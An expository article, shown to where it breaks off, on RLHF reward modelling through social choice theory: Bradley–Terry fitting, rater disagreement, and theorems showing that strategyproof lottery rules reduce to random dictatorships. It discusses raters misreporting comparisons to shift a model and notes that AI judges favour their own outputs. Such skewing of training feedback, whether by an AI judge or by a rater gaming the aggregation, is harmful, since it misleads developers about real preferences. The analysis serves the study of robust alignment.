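# Can a lottery make the aggregation of raters' preferences for reward models resistant to manipulation?

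## From raters' comparisons to a reward signal

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems, especially language models, on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it when nobody can write down exactly what makes an output good but most people can recognise a good one. Many raters supply the judgements, and they don't always agree. RLHF combines their reports into a single score, which the model then learns to raise. An election also combines many people's views into one decision, and a voter can sometimes get a result they prefer by misstating their preferences on the ballot. Social choice theorists, who study collective decisions mathematically, have long asked whether choosing the result partly by lottery can prevent this. Developers could in principle use the same approach when combining raters' judgements.

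### The training pipeline

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as one part of post-training, which turns a model that only continues internet text into an assistant. Post-training also includes training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. RLHF is used mostly for qualities that a program cannot check, such as tone, style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

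A model writes two or more responses to a prompt, and a rater (a person or AI system whose comparisons serve as training data) picks the best one. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later work, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Each contractor ranked between four and nine responses at a time. A ranking of four responses contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36. Some interfaces also ask how strongly the rater prefers the winner, on a scale of five or eight points, but Lambert notes that developers commonly discard this information before training and keep only which response won.

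To turn comparisons into scores, developers use the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. It assumes that every response y to a prompt has a hidden score r(y), and that a rater prefers y to another response y′ with probability

P(y ≻ y′) = exp(r(y)) / (exp(r(y)) + exp(r(y′))) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same number to every score doesn't change it.

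The reward model is a function that learns these scores. Developers usually build it from a language model by replacing the final layer with one that outputs a single number. For each comparison in the data, with y⁺ the response the rater chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, training tries to reduce the loss

−log σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)).

If the reward model scores the two responses equally, the loss is about 0.69. It falls to 0.05 if the chosen response scores 3 points higher than the other and rises to 3.05 if it scores 3 points lower. Minimising the average loss over all comparisons finds the scores that make the observed choices most likely. The formula includes the prompt and the two responses but not who chose between them, so every comparison counts equally, whichever rater made it.

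The last step trains the language model itself, here called the policy: a probability distribution π over responses to each prompt. Training seeks a high average reward but charges a penalty for moving away from the base model π_base, because a policy that chases the reward without restraint ends up exploiting the reward model's mistakes. In the notation of Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, the policy maximises

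E[r(y)] − (1/β)·KL(π ‖ π_base),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL measures how far the two distributions lie apart. Setting the derivative with respect to each probability to zero, while keeping the probabilities at a sum of 1, gives log(π(y)/π_base(y)) = β·r(y) + constant, or

π(y) ∝ π_base(y)·exp(β·r(y)).

Real training only approximates this optimum. β is the tilt strength. (Ouyang and colleagues use the same letter for the weight of the penalty, so a large β in their paper means a weak tilt.) If two responses are equally likely under the base model and their rewards differ by 0.5, the policy produces the higher-reward one 1.6 times as often as the other at β = 1, and 148 times as often at β = 10. Halpern and colleagues point out that a strong tilt can therefore magnify errors that look minor in the reward model. It can also magnify a small distortion that a rater introduces on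 purpose.

### Noise and disagreement

Bradley–Terry treats differences between raters as noise around one true score. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) states the assumption that when raters disagree, pooling their answers recovers the true signal. This is reasonable if the differences come from haste or inattention, since more labels then give a better estimate.

The evidence suggests that a good part of the disagreement is of another kind. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which Ouyang and colleagues considered high. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) found significant disagreement even between raters who understood the task in much the same way and were trying to be consistent. These findings alone don't show how much disagreement comes from carelessness and how much from conviction.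 Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, provides more direct evidence from 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two crowd workers and two screened experts. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of them. In 2,885 comparisons, the experts agreed with each other and so did the crowd workers. The two groups chose opposite winners in 9.2% of these. Chance may account for some of that, since each group had only two people. But the groups diverged about as often when the two competing models were far apart in quality as when they were close, whereas Bradley–Terry noise should have produced fewer clashes when the gap was wide.

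Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, read samples of contested comparisons from two datasets and found that raters disagreed about the length and layout of answers, matters of personal taste, and whether and how the model should refuse a request. A preference for short answers, for example, is not a mistake that a second opinion would correct.

Suppose that half of all raters choose y and half choose y′. They may all find the two equally good and pick at random, or they may form two camps, one firmly preferring y and the other y′. The comparisons look identical in both cases, so Bradley–Terry assigns y and y′ equal scores. These scores are a correct estimate if the raters are indifferent, but divided raters have no common score to estimate, so giving y and y′ equal scores amounts to a decision about how to treat the two camps. This is why Halpern and colleagues write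 that reward modelling under real disagreement becomes "a form of preference aggregation".

A small example, which will recur throughout, makes the problem harder to overlook. Three raters judge three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt:

| Rater | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| Rater 1 | A, B, C |
| Rater 2 | B, C, A |
| Rater 3 | C, A, B |

Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. For Bradley–Terry to reproduce a two-thirds majority, the winner's score must lead by log 2, or about 0.69. So A must lead B by log 2, B must lead C by log 2, and C must lead A by log 2. The three leads must sum to zero, but these sum to 3·log 2, so no scores can satisfy all three conditions. If every pair appears equally often in the data, the best fit gives all three responses the same score, and the policy stays the same as the base model. Each rater is consistent and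 has a clear favourite, but the scores reflect none of this. The training has applied a voting rule that nobody chose. Under idealised conditions, it is a version of the Borda count, which a later section discusses.

The example leaves out much of what makes reward modelling different from an election. Dai and Fleisig (2024) list the differences in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*. An election has a short, fixed list of candidates, voters who can rank them all, and a winner. In reward modelling, the possible responses are unlimited, each rater sees only a few of them, and the result is a function that must also score responses nobody has rated. Dai and Fleisig divide the task into generalising from existing judgements to new responses and aggregating conflicting judgements, and they find that research has dealt almost exclusively with generalising. The example isolates aggregation by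 using one prompt, three responses and complete rankings. A rule that raters can manipulate in this setting is unlikely to become safe merely because a neural network has to generalise from its results.

### Raters with a stake in the result

Raters have no reason to misreport, except to save effort, unless they care how the finished model behaves. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) gives a simple example with ratings from 0 to 10. One rater thinks a response deserves a 3 and expects two others to give it a 6. If the system averages ratings, an honest report leads to a 5. By reporting 0, the rater lowers the average to 4, which is closer to the 3 they think the response deserves.

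Several kinds of rater could have such a stake. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference data for the most popular models, and it is an open question whether these contractors follow their instructions or their own values. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, raise the possibility that some will misreport to reinforce narratives they favour. Ordinary users also supply data when a chatbot shows them two answers side by side or offers a thumbs-up button, and they will use the next version. Organised groups such as campaigns or companies could submit data through either channel with many accounts at once, which is why Conitzer and colleagues consider protection against multiple identities relevant to voting over the internet.

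AI judges now make many of the comparisons. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, for example, a language model decides which of two responses better fits a written principle. An AI judge can act like an interested party even without intentions. Lambert reports that such judges tend to prefer their own responses to those of other models, and describes AI feedback as low in noise and high in bias. The three AI judges that Jha tested agreed with the crowd workers more than with the experts, by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points.

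Dai and Fleisig consider resistance to strategic raters "a less pressing concern" when there are very many options and the product is a scoring function instead of a winner. They cite work on simple classifiers in which around 10% of the raters had to coordinate before the learned model changed substantially. One person among thousands will rarely shift a general-purpose reward model by much. But raters care about what the policy does, not about the scores themselves, and a strong tilt towards high-scoring responses turns small differences in score into large differences in behaviour. Raters are also spread unevenly over topics. On a narrow subject, a few of them may supply most of the comparisons, so 10% of the raters on that subject is not many people.

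### What it means for a rule to resist manipulation

Rater 1 ranks response A first, B second and C third, or ABC for short. Rater 1's utilities, the values they place on the responses, are 1 for A, 0.9 for B and 0 for C. Rater 1 therefore regards B as nearly as good as A and C as worthless, but the ranking shows only the order.

A lottery assigns each response a probability, and its expected utility for a rater is the average of that rater's utilities, weighted by those probabilities. An equal draw among A, B and C has an expected utility of (1 + 0.9 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.63 for Rater 1. A lottery rule, or "social decision scheme" in the technical literature, turns all the raters' rankings into a lottery.

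Now take a lottery rule that many people would find fair. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a majority comparison. Let the rule select the Condorcet winner if one exists, and otherwise draw among the three responses with equal chances. Rater 1 considers reporting BAC, with the top two responses swapped:

| Comparison | All raters honest | Rater 1 reports BAC |
|---|---|---|
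| A against B | A wins 2–1 | B wins 2–1 |
| B against C | B wins 2–1 | B wins 2–1 |
| C against A | C wins 2–1 | C wins 2–1 |

If everyone reports honestly, the majority preferences form a cycle, so there is no Condorcet winner and Rater 1 gets the equal draw, worth 0.63. Rater 1's false report makes B the Condorcet winner, so Rater 1 gets B for certain, worth 0.9, and gains about 0.27 by lying.

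Whether Rater 1 gains by lying depends on the utilities. If Rater 1 valued B at only 0.2, an honest ranking would give them an expected utility of 0.4, and the lie would give them 0.2. With A at 1 and C at 0, the swap raises Rater 1's expected utility exactly when they value B above 0.5. A developer sees only rankings and cannot tell which case applies, so the standard definition covers all of them. A rule is strategyproof if no rater can raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever the others report and whatever utilities fit the rater's true ranking.

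*Relaxed Notions of Condorcet-Consistency and Efficiency for Strategyproof Social Decision Schemes* (Brandt, Lederer and Romen, 2022) gives an equivalent test that needs no utilities. For every option x, no false report may give the rater a higher chance of getting x or something at least as good than the honest report does. In the example, Rater 1 has a two-thirds chance of getting A or B by reporting honestly but is certain to get one of them by lying, so the rule fails the test.

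Two looser standards will also matter. A rule is weakly strategyproof unless some misreport raises a rater's expected utility under every utility function that fits their ranking. Rater 1's swap does not violate this standard, because it helps them only for some values of B. A rule is ε-strategyproof if no misreport raises a rater's expected utility by more than ε, and the rule above is not ε-strategyproof for any ε below 0.27.

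Kleine Buening and colleagues apply these ideas to RLHF. They define a rater's utility as the expected reward of the final policy under the rater's own reward function. A rater misreports by labelling all their comparisons as someone with a different reward function would, rather than by flipping a few labels.

Strategyproofness alone is easy to achieve. A rule that always selects Rater 1's favourite is strategyproof, since Rater 1 already gets the best result and nobody else has any influence. But it isn't anonymous. An anonymous rule treats all raters alike, so two raters could exchange their reports without changing the result. (Whether AI training should follow this democratic norm is debatable, and Conitzer and colleagues mention giving more weight to experienced raters.) One can restore anonymity by ignoring the reports and drawing among all the responses with equal chances. Nobody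 can gain by lying, because the reports don't affect the draw. But if we add a response D that all three raters rank last, the draw selects it a quarter of the time. An ex post efficient rule would never select D, because it gives no probability to an option if another is at least as good for every rater and better for some. In the original example, this condition rules out no response, because the raters disagree about every pair.

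### Where chance can enter

Labelling for training already involves chance. Most comparisons go to one rater or a few from a larger pool, and who gets which comparison is largely accidental. Constitutional AI similarly draws a principle at random to guide the AI judge. With enough data these draws average out, and the reward model learns what share of the pool prefers each response. A false label counts toward that share just as an honest one does, so this kind of random assignment doesn't remove the reason to misreport. The incentive could be different if the draw alone settled the outcome, with one rater's answer to one comparison deciding between two responses.

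A developer could also choose a reward function by lottery. The developer would fit a separate reward function to each rater or group of raters, rather than pooling all comparisons, then draw one and use it alone to train the model or to answer. Halpern and colleagues survey existing methods that cluster raters and fit a reward model to each cluster, and another that builds a small set of reward functions whose combined choices match the population's. A system can then sample from the resulting policies. If the developer draws once, before training, the same rater's reward function shapes the answers to every user on every prompt. Drawing again for each request keeps the chances on any single prompt the same but prevents one rater's view from governing all the answers.

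Finally, chance can decide which response the policy returns. Language models normally sample their answers, so a policy is already a lottery over responses. Conitzer and colleagues suggest choosing a distribution over responses instead of a single response, partly because any one answer to a controversial question leaves something out. An aggregation rule could then set the target probabilities, and training would teach the policy to match them. But sampling alone does not prevent manipulation. Under π(y) ∝ π_base(y)·exp(β·r(y)), a false report that raises B's score also raises B's probability. Whether a rater benefits from lying depends on how the probabilities respond to the reports.

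The question is therefore whether randomizing the labelling, the choice of reward function or the response can remove a rater's gain from misreporting without unacceptable drawbacks. A lottery may sometimes select a response when all raters prefer the same alternative, or it may lose a compromise such as B, which Rater 1 likes almost as much as A. It may also be impractical if the rule works for three responses and three complete rankings but gives a developer nothing to train a model on.

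## What is impossible with two, three and four or more options

### Two options

Rater 1's false report helped them because there was a third response to avoid. If only A and B are available, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. Raters 1 and 3 prefer A and Rater 2 prefers B, so A wins by two votes to one. Rater 1 can change this result only by voting for B, and then B wins. With two options, a false vote can only help the option the rater likes less, no matter how strongly they prefer the other.

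Majority voting belongs to a large family of rules that Roy, Sadhukhan and Sen call voting by committees in *Recent Results on Strategy-Proofness of Random Social Choice Functions* (2021). Each rule is defined by a list of winning coalitions, which are groups of raters who can secure A if all of them vote for it. The list must include the full set of raters but not the empty set, and a winning coalition must still win when more raters join it. The rule is majority voting if the list consists of all groups of more than half the raters, and Rater 1 is a dictator if it consists of all groups that include Rater 1. A rule is unanimous if an option that every rater ranks first gets probability 1. With two options, a lottery rule is both unanimous and strategyproof exactly when it is a lottery over committee rules.

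Anonymity narrows the family to rules that count votes. The developer selects A if at least q of the n raters vote for it, where the threshold q is either fixed or drawn by lot. A fixed q just above n/2 gives majority voting. If every q from 1 to n is equally likely and k raters vote for A, then A wins with probability k/n, the same as if the developer drew one rater at random and followed their vote. Both rules, and every mixture of them, are safe from manipulation. With three options, the developer largely loses the choice between majority voting and a randomly drawn rater.

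### One winner from three or more options

An obvious way to extend majority voting to three responses is a knockout, in which A faces B and the winner faces C. In the running example, A beats B by two votes to one and then loses to C by two votes to one, so Rater 1's worst response wins. If Rater 1 reports BAC instead, B beats A and then C, which raises Rater 1's utility from 0 to 0.9. This lie benefits Rater 1 under every utility function that fits the ranking ABC, because B is better than C under all of them.

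Changing the order of the matches or the method of counting doesn't remove the problem. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, and Mark Satterthwaite, in a 1975 paper, independently proved what is now called the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It covers any rule that takes rankings and returns one option without using chance. If raters may hold any ranking and at least three options can win, the rule is either manipulable or a dictatorship. Only options that can actually win count towards the three, so a rule that only ever returns A or B is a two-option rule, even if the raters rank a hundred responses.

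A rule that leaves two options tied is incomplete until someone specifies how to break the tie. If a coin toss breaks it, the rule already produces lotteries. Gibbard therefore turned to lottery rules.

### Strategyproof lottery rules, swap by swap

Gibbard (1977, *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*) identified every strategyproof lottery rule for raters who rank options without ties. The analysis is based on the smallest possible change to a report, a swap of two neighbouring options in one rater's ranking, such as when Rater 1 changes ABC to BAC.

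A rule is monotonic (Gibbard's word is "nonperverse") if moving an option up by a swap never lowers its probability. A rule is localized if swapping two neighbouring options changes only their probabilities. Since the probabilities add up to 1, one option gains what the other loses. Gibbard proved that a lottery rule is strategyproof exactly when it is both monotonic and localized.

A strategyproof rule must be localized. Suppose instead that a swap changes the combined probability of a group of options that is at the top of the ranking both before and after. A rater may value everything in that group at almost 1 and everything below it at almost 0. If the swap raises the group's probability, such a rater gains by making the swap falsely. If the swap lowers it, a rater with these values whose true ranking is the swapped one gains by reporting the original ranking. The rule from the previous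 section, which selects the Condorcet winner or, if there is none, draws each option with equal probability, can be manipulated for this reason. When Rater 1 swaps A and B, the probability of C drops from one third to zero, although C hasn't moved in anyone's ranking.

Monotonicity is also needed. If moving B above A lowered B's probability in a localized rule, A's probability would rise by the same amount, so a rater who prefers A to B could gain by ranking A below B.

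The two conditions are also sufficient. A rater can turn their true ranking into any false one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring options, each time putting an option above one they actually prefer. To get from ABC to CBA, for example, Rater 1 moves C above B, then C above A, then B above A. Under a monotonic and localized rule, each swap either changes nothing or moves probability from a better option to a worse one, so the whole series cannot raise the rater's expected utility, whatever their utilities are.

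### One rater or two options

Being localized restricts a rule more than the definition suggests, because the effect of one rater swapping A and B can depend only on that rater's own ranking and on how the other raters order A against B. Suppose Rater 1 swaps A and B, which raises B's probability by some amount. Rater 2 can't change that amount by moving C. If Rater 2 swaps A and C, B's probability stays the same whether or not Rater 1 has swapped, so B's gain from Rater 1's swap stays the same too. If Rater 2 swaps B and C, A's probability stays the same in both cases, so A's loss from Rater 1's swap doesn't change, and B's gain equals that loss.

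Gibbard showed that this effect is always a sum of two terms. One depends on Rater 1's ranking alone, and the other on everyone's preferences between A and B. Adding up such terms over all raters and all pairs gives the main theorem. Every strategyproof lottery rule d has the form

d = α₁d₁ + α₂d₂ + … + α_k d_k,

where the weights α are positive and sum to 1, and each d_t is itself strategyproof and is either unilateral or duple. In a unilateral rule, one fixed rater's report determines the lottery and the other reports have no effect. An example from Roy and colleagues gives probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 to one rater's first, second and third choices. In a duple rule, only two fixed options can ever be selected, as when the raters vote on A against B and nothing else is considered. A developer could carry out any strategyproof rule by first drawing one of its components with the probabilities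 α and then applying that component to the reports.

Gibbard gave three examples of mixtures of unilateral and duple rules and called them unattractive. The first draws a ballot from a hat and selects its top option. The second draws two options from a hat and chooses between them by majority vote. The third tosses a coin to choose between these two methods. He considered every such mixture "grossly defective" as a way for a community to decide.

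Roy and colleagues are less critical. They point out that unilateral rules for different raters and duple rules for different pairs combine into a large class of lottery rules, some of them ethically attractive. One of these gives each option a probability proportional to its Borda points. It is anonymous and strategyproof, and it uses every position on every ballot. But with three options, where each ranking gives 2, 1 and 0 points, an option that all raters rank first gets only two thirds of the points, and so has only a two-thirds chance of being chosen. Much of the disagreement is about how bad that is. In an election, a one-third chance of rejecting a unanimous favourite would be absurd. For a language model that answers the same prompt many times, and whose developers want some variety, the harm depends on how much worse the other responses are.

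### Efficiency and random dictatorship

With three or more options, every strategyproof and ex post efficient lottery rule is a random dictatorship, which draws one rater with fixed probabilities and selects that rater's favourite. Gibbard credits this corollary to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein.

It follows quickly from the mixture theorem. A duple component that can select only A or B selects one of them even if every rater prefers C to both, so an efficient rule can't contain it. That leaves only unilateral components. Suppose Rater 1 controls one of these and ranks x above y. If all the other raters also ranked x above y, efficiency would require y to have no chance. But the other raters' rankings don't affect this component, so it can't select y, however they rank the options. The same is true of every option below Rater 1's favourite, so the component always selects that favourite.

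With only two options, the argument fails at its first step because there is no third option, C, for everyone to prefer. A duple rule on A and B then covers every option, and majority voting is such a rule.

Roy and colleagues state the theorem with unanimity in place of efficiency. Unanimity is a weaker requirement, since it applies only when all raters share a favourite, but it also leads to a random dictatorship. If the rule must also be anonymous, each rater is drawn with probability 1/n. Brandt and colleagues note that the theorem also excludes any strategyproof rule that always selects a Condorcet winner when one exists. An option that every rater ranks first is a Condorcet winner, so such a rule would be unanimous and therefore a random dictatorship. But a random dictatorship can select one rater's favourite even when a majority prefers another option.

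A stronger efficiency requirement rules out the lottery as well. If Rater 1 is paired with a rater who values C at 1, B at 0.9 and A at 0, drawing one of them at random gives A and C probabilities of one half each, and each rater an expected utility of 0.5. Selecting B for certain would give both raters 0.9. Ex post efficiency doesn't prevent this loss, because it compares single options, and neither A nor C is worse than another option for both raters. Gibbard also considered ex ante efficiency, which forbids a lottery if some other lottery gives every rater a higher expected utility. Any random dictatorship that can draw more than one rater violates this requirement for some utilities like those above, where every rater would prefer a compromise. With three or more options, a rule that is strategyproof and ex ante efficient must therefore have one permanent dictator.

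The older theorem on deterministic rules also follows. If a rule always gives some option probability 1, every component of its mixture must select that same option. Each component is therefore identical to the rule, so the rule itself must be unilateral or duple.

### A proof for two raters and three responses

The mixture theorem takes several pages to prove, but for two raters and three responses a short direct argument leads to random dictatorship. Roy and colleagues give a version for any number of responses. Assume the rule is unanimous, and that it is strategyproof and therefore monotonic and localized.

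Suppose that Rater 1's favourite is A and Rater 2's is B. The first step is to show that C gets no probability. If Rater 1's ranking is ABC, they could get B for certain by reporting it as their favourite, since the two raters would then agree. If the honest report gave C any chance, that lie would raise the probability of getting A or B to 1, and the rule would not be strategyproof. The same reasoning applies to Rater 2 if their ranking is BAC.

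The remaining case has Rater 1 reporting ACB and Rater 2 reporting BCA, so that C is a compromise. Call the probabilities of A and B here α and β. Two routes lead from this pair of rankings to the pair ABC and BAC:

1. Rater 1 swaps C and B first. A isn't involved, so it keeps probability α. Rater 1's ranking is now ABC, so C has no chance and B gets 1 − α. Rater 2 then swaps C and A, which leaves B's probability alone. A ends with α.
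2. Rater 2 swaps C and A first. B keeps β, C has no chance, and A gets 1 − β. Rater 1 then swaps C and B, which leaves A's probability alone. A ends with 1 − β.

Both routes end at the same reports, so α = 1 − β. When C is the compromise, the probabilities of A and B therefore sum to 1, and C is chosen with probability 0. This holds even if both raters consider C nearly as good as their favourite.

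It remains to show that α is the same for every pair of different favourites. Reordering the options below a rater's favourite doesn't affect the favourite's probability, so only the favourites matter. Suppose Rater 1 ranks ACB and then swaps A and C. B isn't involved and keeps 1 − α, so C, the new favourite, gets the α that A had. Therefore, whenever one rater's favourite changes to the response that was nobody's favourite, each rater's favourite gets the same probability as before. If we write Rater 1's favourite before Rater 2's, such changes lead from AB to CB, CA, BA, BC and AC, which covers every pair of different favourites. Rater 1's favourite thus always gets α and Rater 2's gets 1 − α, just as if the developer drew Rater 1 with probability α. When the raters have the same favourite, unanimity gives the same result.

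This last step needs the third response. With only A and B, the only way from AB to BA is through a case in which the raters agree, so the shares may differ. For example, the rule "select A unless both raters prefer B" is strategyproof, but it selects Rater 1's preferred response under AB and Rater 2's under BA. Roy and colleagues note that induction on the number of raters extends the theorem to more than two raters.

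Several assumptions could still be relaxed. Gibbard's raters rank options without ties, and the mixture theorem fails if ties are allowed. Suppose Rater 1 picks their favourite and, if they have several, Rater 2 chooses among those. This rule is strategyproof, but it isn't unilateral, because Rater 2 sometimes has an influence, and it isn't duple either. Allowing ties doesn't help much, because the theorem still applies whenever nobody is indifferent. It can even make things worse. Brandl, Brandt and Suksompong prove in *The Impossibility of Extending Random Dictatorship to Weak Preferences* (2015) that with at least four raters and four options, no extension of random dictatorship to tied rankings is anonymous, neutral (treating all options alike), efficient in a sense stronger than ex post efficiency, and even weakly strategyproof. Weak strategyproofness is much easier to satisfy for rankings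 without ties. Brandt and Lederer show in *Weak Strategyproofness in Randomized Social Choice* (2024) that the rule which selects a Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise draws equally, satisfies it.

### Reporting intensities

A rule based only on rankings cannot identify B as a good compromise for Rater 1. *Strategy-proof Cardinal Decision Schemes* (Dutta, Peters and Sen, 2005) gives an extreme example with 1,000 voters and 1,001 options. Each voter has a different favourite and ranks the remaining option second, so a random dictatorship never selects that option. If voters could report utilities, perhaps a rule could find such an option without giving them a reason to lie.

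The economist Aanund Hylland showed in an unpublished 1980 paper that, with three or more options, a unanimous and strategyproof rule must still be a random dictatorship even if raters report utilities. Each rater gives every option a utility, scaled so that their favourite has 1 and their worst option 0, but the rule can use only each rater's favourite.

The proof is harder than for rankings, because a change in one reported utility could alter every probability. Dutta and colleagues found a simpler proof. Suppose Rater 1's favourite is A, and Rater 2 values B at 1 and A at 1 − η. Rater 2 could get A for certain by also naming it as their favourite, so an honest report must give them an expected utility of at least 1 − η. As η shrinks towards zero, this forces all the probability onto A and B. Dutta and colleagues show that the shares in these extreme cases are the same for every pair of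 different favourites. They then show that if a compromise had a positive probability under any other utilities, one of the raters could gain by lying.

The argument depends on raters who value their first and second choices almost equally. Dutta and colleagues therefore asked what happens if any two different utilities are at least some η apart. For two raters and three options, they found a rule that does give a compromise some probability. Suppose the reported rankings are ABC and CBA. If both raters value B at 0.5 or more, B gets probability 2d, and A and C get 0.5 − d each. Otherwise A and C get 0.5 each. A rater who values B at less than 0.5 has no reason to overstate that value, because B's probability is taken equally from their best and worst options.

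A different lie limits the size of d. Take a rater who ranks B first and A a close second, and who faces someone reporting CBA. An honest report gives B and C one half each. By reporting ABC and a high value for B, the rater would turn B from a favourite into a compromise. C would then lose d, but A would receive 0.5 − d that could have gone to B. The lie doesn't pay as long as d ≤ η(0.5 − d), or

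d ≤ η / (2(1 + η)).

B's probability can reach 1/5 if utilities differ by at least 1/4, but only 1/9 if they differ by at least 1/8. Dutta and colleagues prove that if a sequence of unanimous and strategyproof rules converges as η approaches zero, its limit is a random dictatorship. They suspect that with four or more options, few such rules exist even at a fixed η.

Developers therefore don't lose a simple remedy for manipulation when they discard raters' answers about how strongly they prefer a response. The minimum gap η must exist in how raters actually value the responses. A form with only five or eight levels doesn't guarantee this gap, because a rater can still find two responses almost equally good.

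### Shortlists instead of single responses

A rule might also select several responses and leave the final choice for later. Karmokar, Kumar and Sadhukhan (2026), in *Strategy-Proof Probabilistic Social Choice Correspondences Under Conditional Expected Utility*, study rules that return a lottery over sets of options. They treat the selected set as a shortlist from which some later procedure picks one option. Raters report how they rank the possible sets, and that ranking depends on what they expect the later procedure to do. If a rater assigns each option x a utility v(x) and a weight λ(x) for its chance of being picked, a set X is worth

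v(X) = Σ v(x)·λ(x) / Σ λ(x), with both sums over the options in X.

If Rater 1 expects an equal draw, the shortlist {A, B} is worth 0.95 to them and {A, C} is worth 0.5. If they believe A is five times as likely as C to survive the final stage, {A, C} is worth 0.83.

When raters may hold any such beliefs and there are three or more options, a unanimous and strategyproof rule must be a random dictatorship. It never shortlists more than one option, so allowing longer shortlists has no effect.

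More rules are strategyproof when all raters expect an equal draw from the shortlist. A bi-dictatorship shortlists the favourites of two fixed raters, or a single option if they agree. With two or three raters, the unanimous and strategyproof rules are exactly the random bi-dictatorships, which draw the pair of raters by lot and may draw the same rater twice. With four or more raters and exactly three options, Karmokar and colleagues found a larger class, the coalition-weighted rules, in which an option's probability depends on which coalition of raters ranks it first. Some of these cannot be produced by a lottery over deterministic strategyproof rules. With four or more options, only random bi-dictatorships remain.

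For a developer who eventually needs one response, the gain is smaller than it looks. Suppose the developer picks a response from the shortlist by an equal draw. The whole procedure then turns reported preferences into a lottery over single responses. No lie improves a rater's lottery over shortlists, so no lie raises their expected utility from the final response either. By Hylland's theorem, the final probabilities must be those of a random dictatorship. For instance, a bi-dictatorship of Raters 1 and 2 gives A and B one half each, exactly as if the developer had drawn one of the two raters. The additional rules for three options can change which shortlists appear and how often, but not how often each response wins.

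### Why pairwise questions don't restore the two-option case

The theorems for three or more options concern how many responses the procedure can end up selecting, not how many appear in each question. They can therefore still apply to reward modelling, even though RLHF interfaces usually show raters two responses at a time and majority voting is strategyproof with two options.

The knockout decided each match by a majority vote between two responses, yet Rater 1 still gained by lying. Their false answer about A and B gave them a worse result in that match, but it also decided which response would meet C. If the developer had used only the vote between A and B, Rater 1 would have had no reason to lie.

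Suppose that a reward model is trained on data in which every pair of the three responses appears equally often, and that the base model gives all three the same probability. With honest answers, as the previous section showed, the scores are equal and each response keeps a probability of one third. Now suppose Rater 1 gives one false answer, saying that B is better than A. The best Bradley–Terry fit then gives B a score of about 0.47, C a score of 0 and A a score of −0.47. With a tilt strength of 1, the policy produces B 50% of the time, C 31% and A 19%. C's probability has fallen from 33% to 31% although no one changed an answer about C, so the rule isn't localized and therefore isn't strategyproof. Rater 1's expected utility rises from 0.633 to 0.640, a tiny gain at this tilt strength.

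Gibbard's more general theorems also cover procedures that don't ask for rankings. The 1973 paper deals with "game forms", in which people's actions determine an outcome. The actions might be rankings, approvals, ratings or a series of pairwise answers. An action is dominant if it serves a person's preferences at least as well as any other, whatever everyone else does. Without chance, only a trivial procedure can guarantee every participant a dominant action for all possible preferences. *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes* (Gibbard, 1978) extends the analysis to lotteries. If the numbers of options, participants and actions are finite, and everyone has a dominant action whatever their utilities, the procedure is again a mixture of parts that one person controls and parts that can produce only two fixed outcomes. Changing what raters are asked therefore cannot avoid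 the restriction, as long as they may have any preferences and care only about the final response.

In some procedures, a pairwise question is only a choice between two options. A chatbot might show a user two answers and keep the one they click, using the click for nothing else. In Gibbard's example, a draw from a hat fixes the two options before anyone's vote counts, and the votes decide only between them. A false vote can then only replace an option the voter prefers with one they like less. However, the draw may produce two responses that every rater considers worse than some other response. Such a procedure also goes against the purpose of a reward model, which is to let each comparison affect the scores of many responses.

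### The thresholds

The table lists the results for raters who may hold any preferences. Unless a row gives a different requirement, the rules that remain possible are strategyproof and choose a unanimous favourite with probability 1.

| Theorem | Kind of outcome | Options needed | What remains from there on | What survives below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbard–Satterthwaite | One option, no chance | 3 that can win | A single dictator | Majority voting and other committee rules |
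| Gibbard's random dictatorship theorem | Lottery based on rankings | 3 | Random dictatorships | Lotteries over committee rules |
| Gibbard, with ex ante efficiency | Lottery based on rankings | 3 | A single dictator | Lotteries over committee rules |
| Hylland | Lottery based on reported utilities | 3 | Random dictatorships | The same as for rankings, since scaled utilities for two options show only the favourite |
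| Karmokar and colleagues, any beliefs about the final choice | Lottery over shortlists | 3 | Random dictatorships | Majority voting |
| Karmokar and colleagues, equal draw, two or three raters | Lottery over shortlists | 3 | Random bi-dictatorships | Majority voting |
| Karmokar and colleagues, equal draw, four or more raters | Lottery over shortlists | 4 | Random bi-dictatorships | With three options, the larger class of coalition-weighted rules |
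| Brandl and colleagues, weak strategyproofness and stronger efficiency | Lottery based on rankings with ties | 4, with at least four raters | No anonymous and neutral extension of random dictatorship | The theorem doesn't cover three options |

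## One score per response: the standard reward model and other rankings

A reward model ranks all the responses to a prompt by giving each one a score. Raters might have less reason to lie if they influence a whole ranking instead of a single winner, but that depends on which ranking the developer produces. Under idealised conditions, the standard method gives the same ranking as the Borda count, a voting rule.

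### Why Bradley–Terry scores follow the Borda count

A ballot in a Borda election gives each candidate one point for every candidate ranked below it. With three responses, the ranking ABC is worth 2 points to A, 1 to B and none to C. The same idea works for comparisons. The Borda score of a response y is the probability that a randomly drawn rater prefers y to a randomly drawn candidate z:

Borda(y) = average over z of P(y ≻ z),

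where P(y ≻ z) is the share of raters who prefer y to z.

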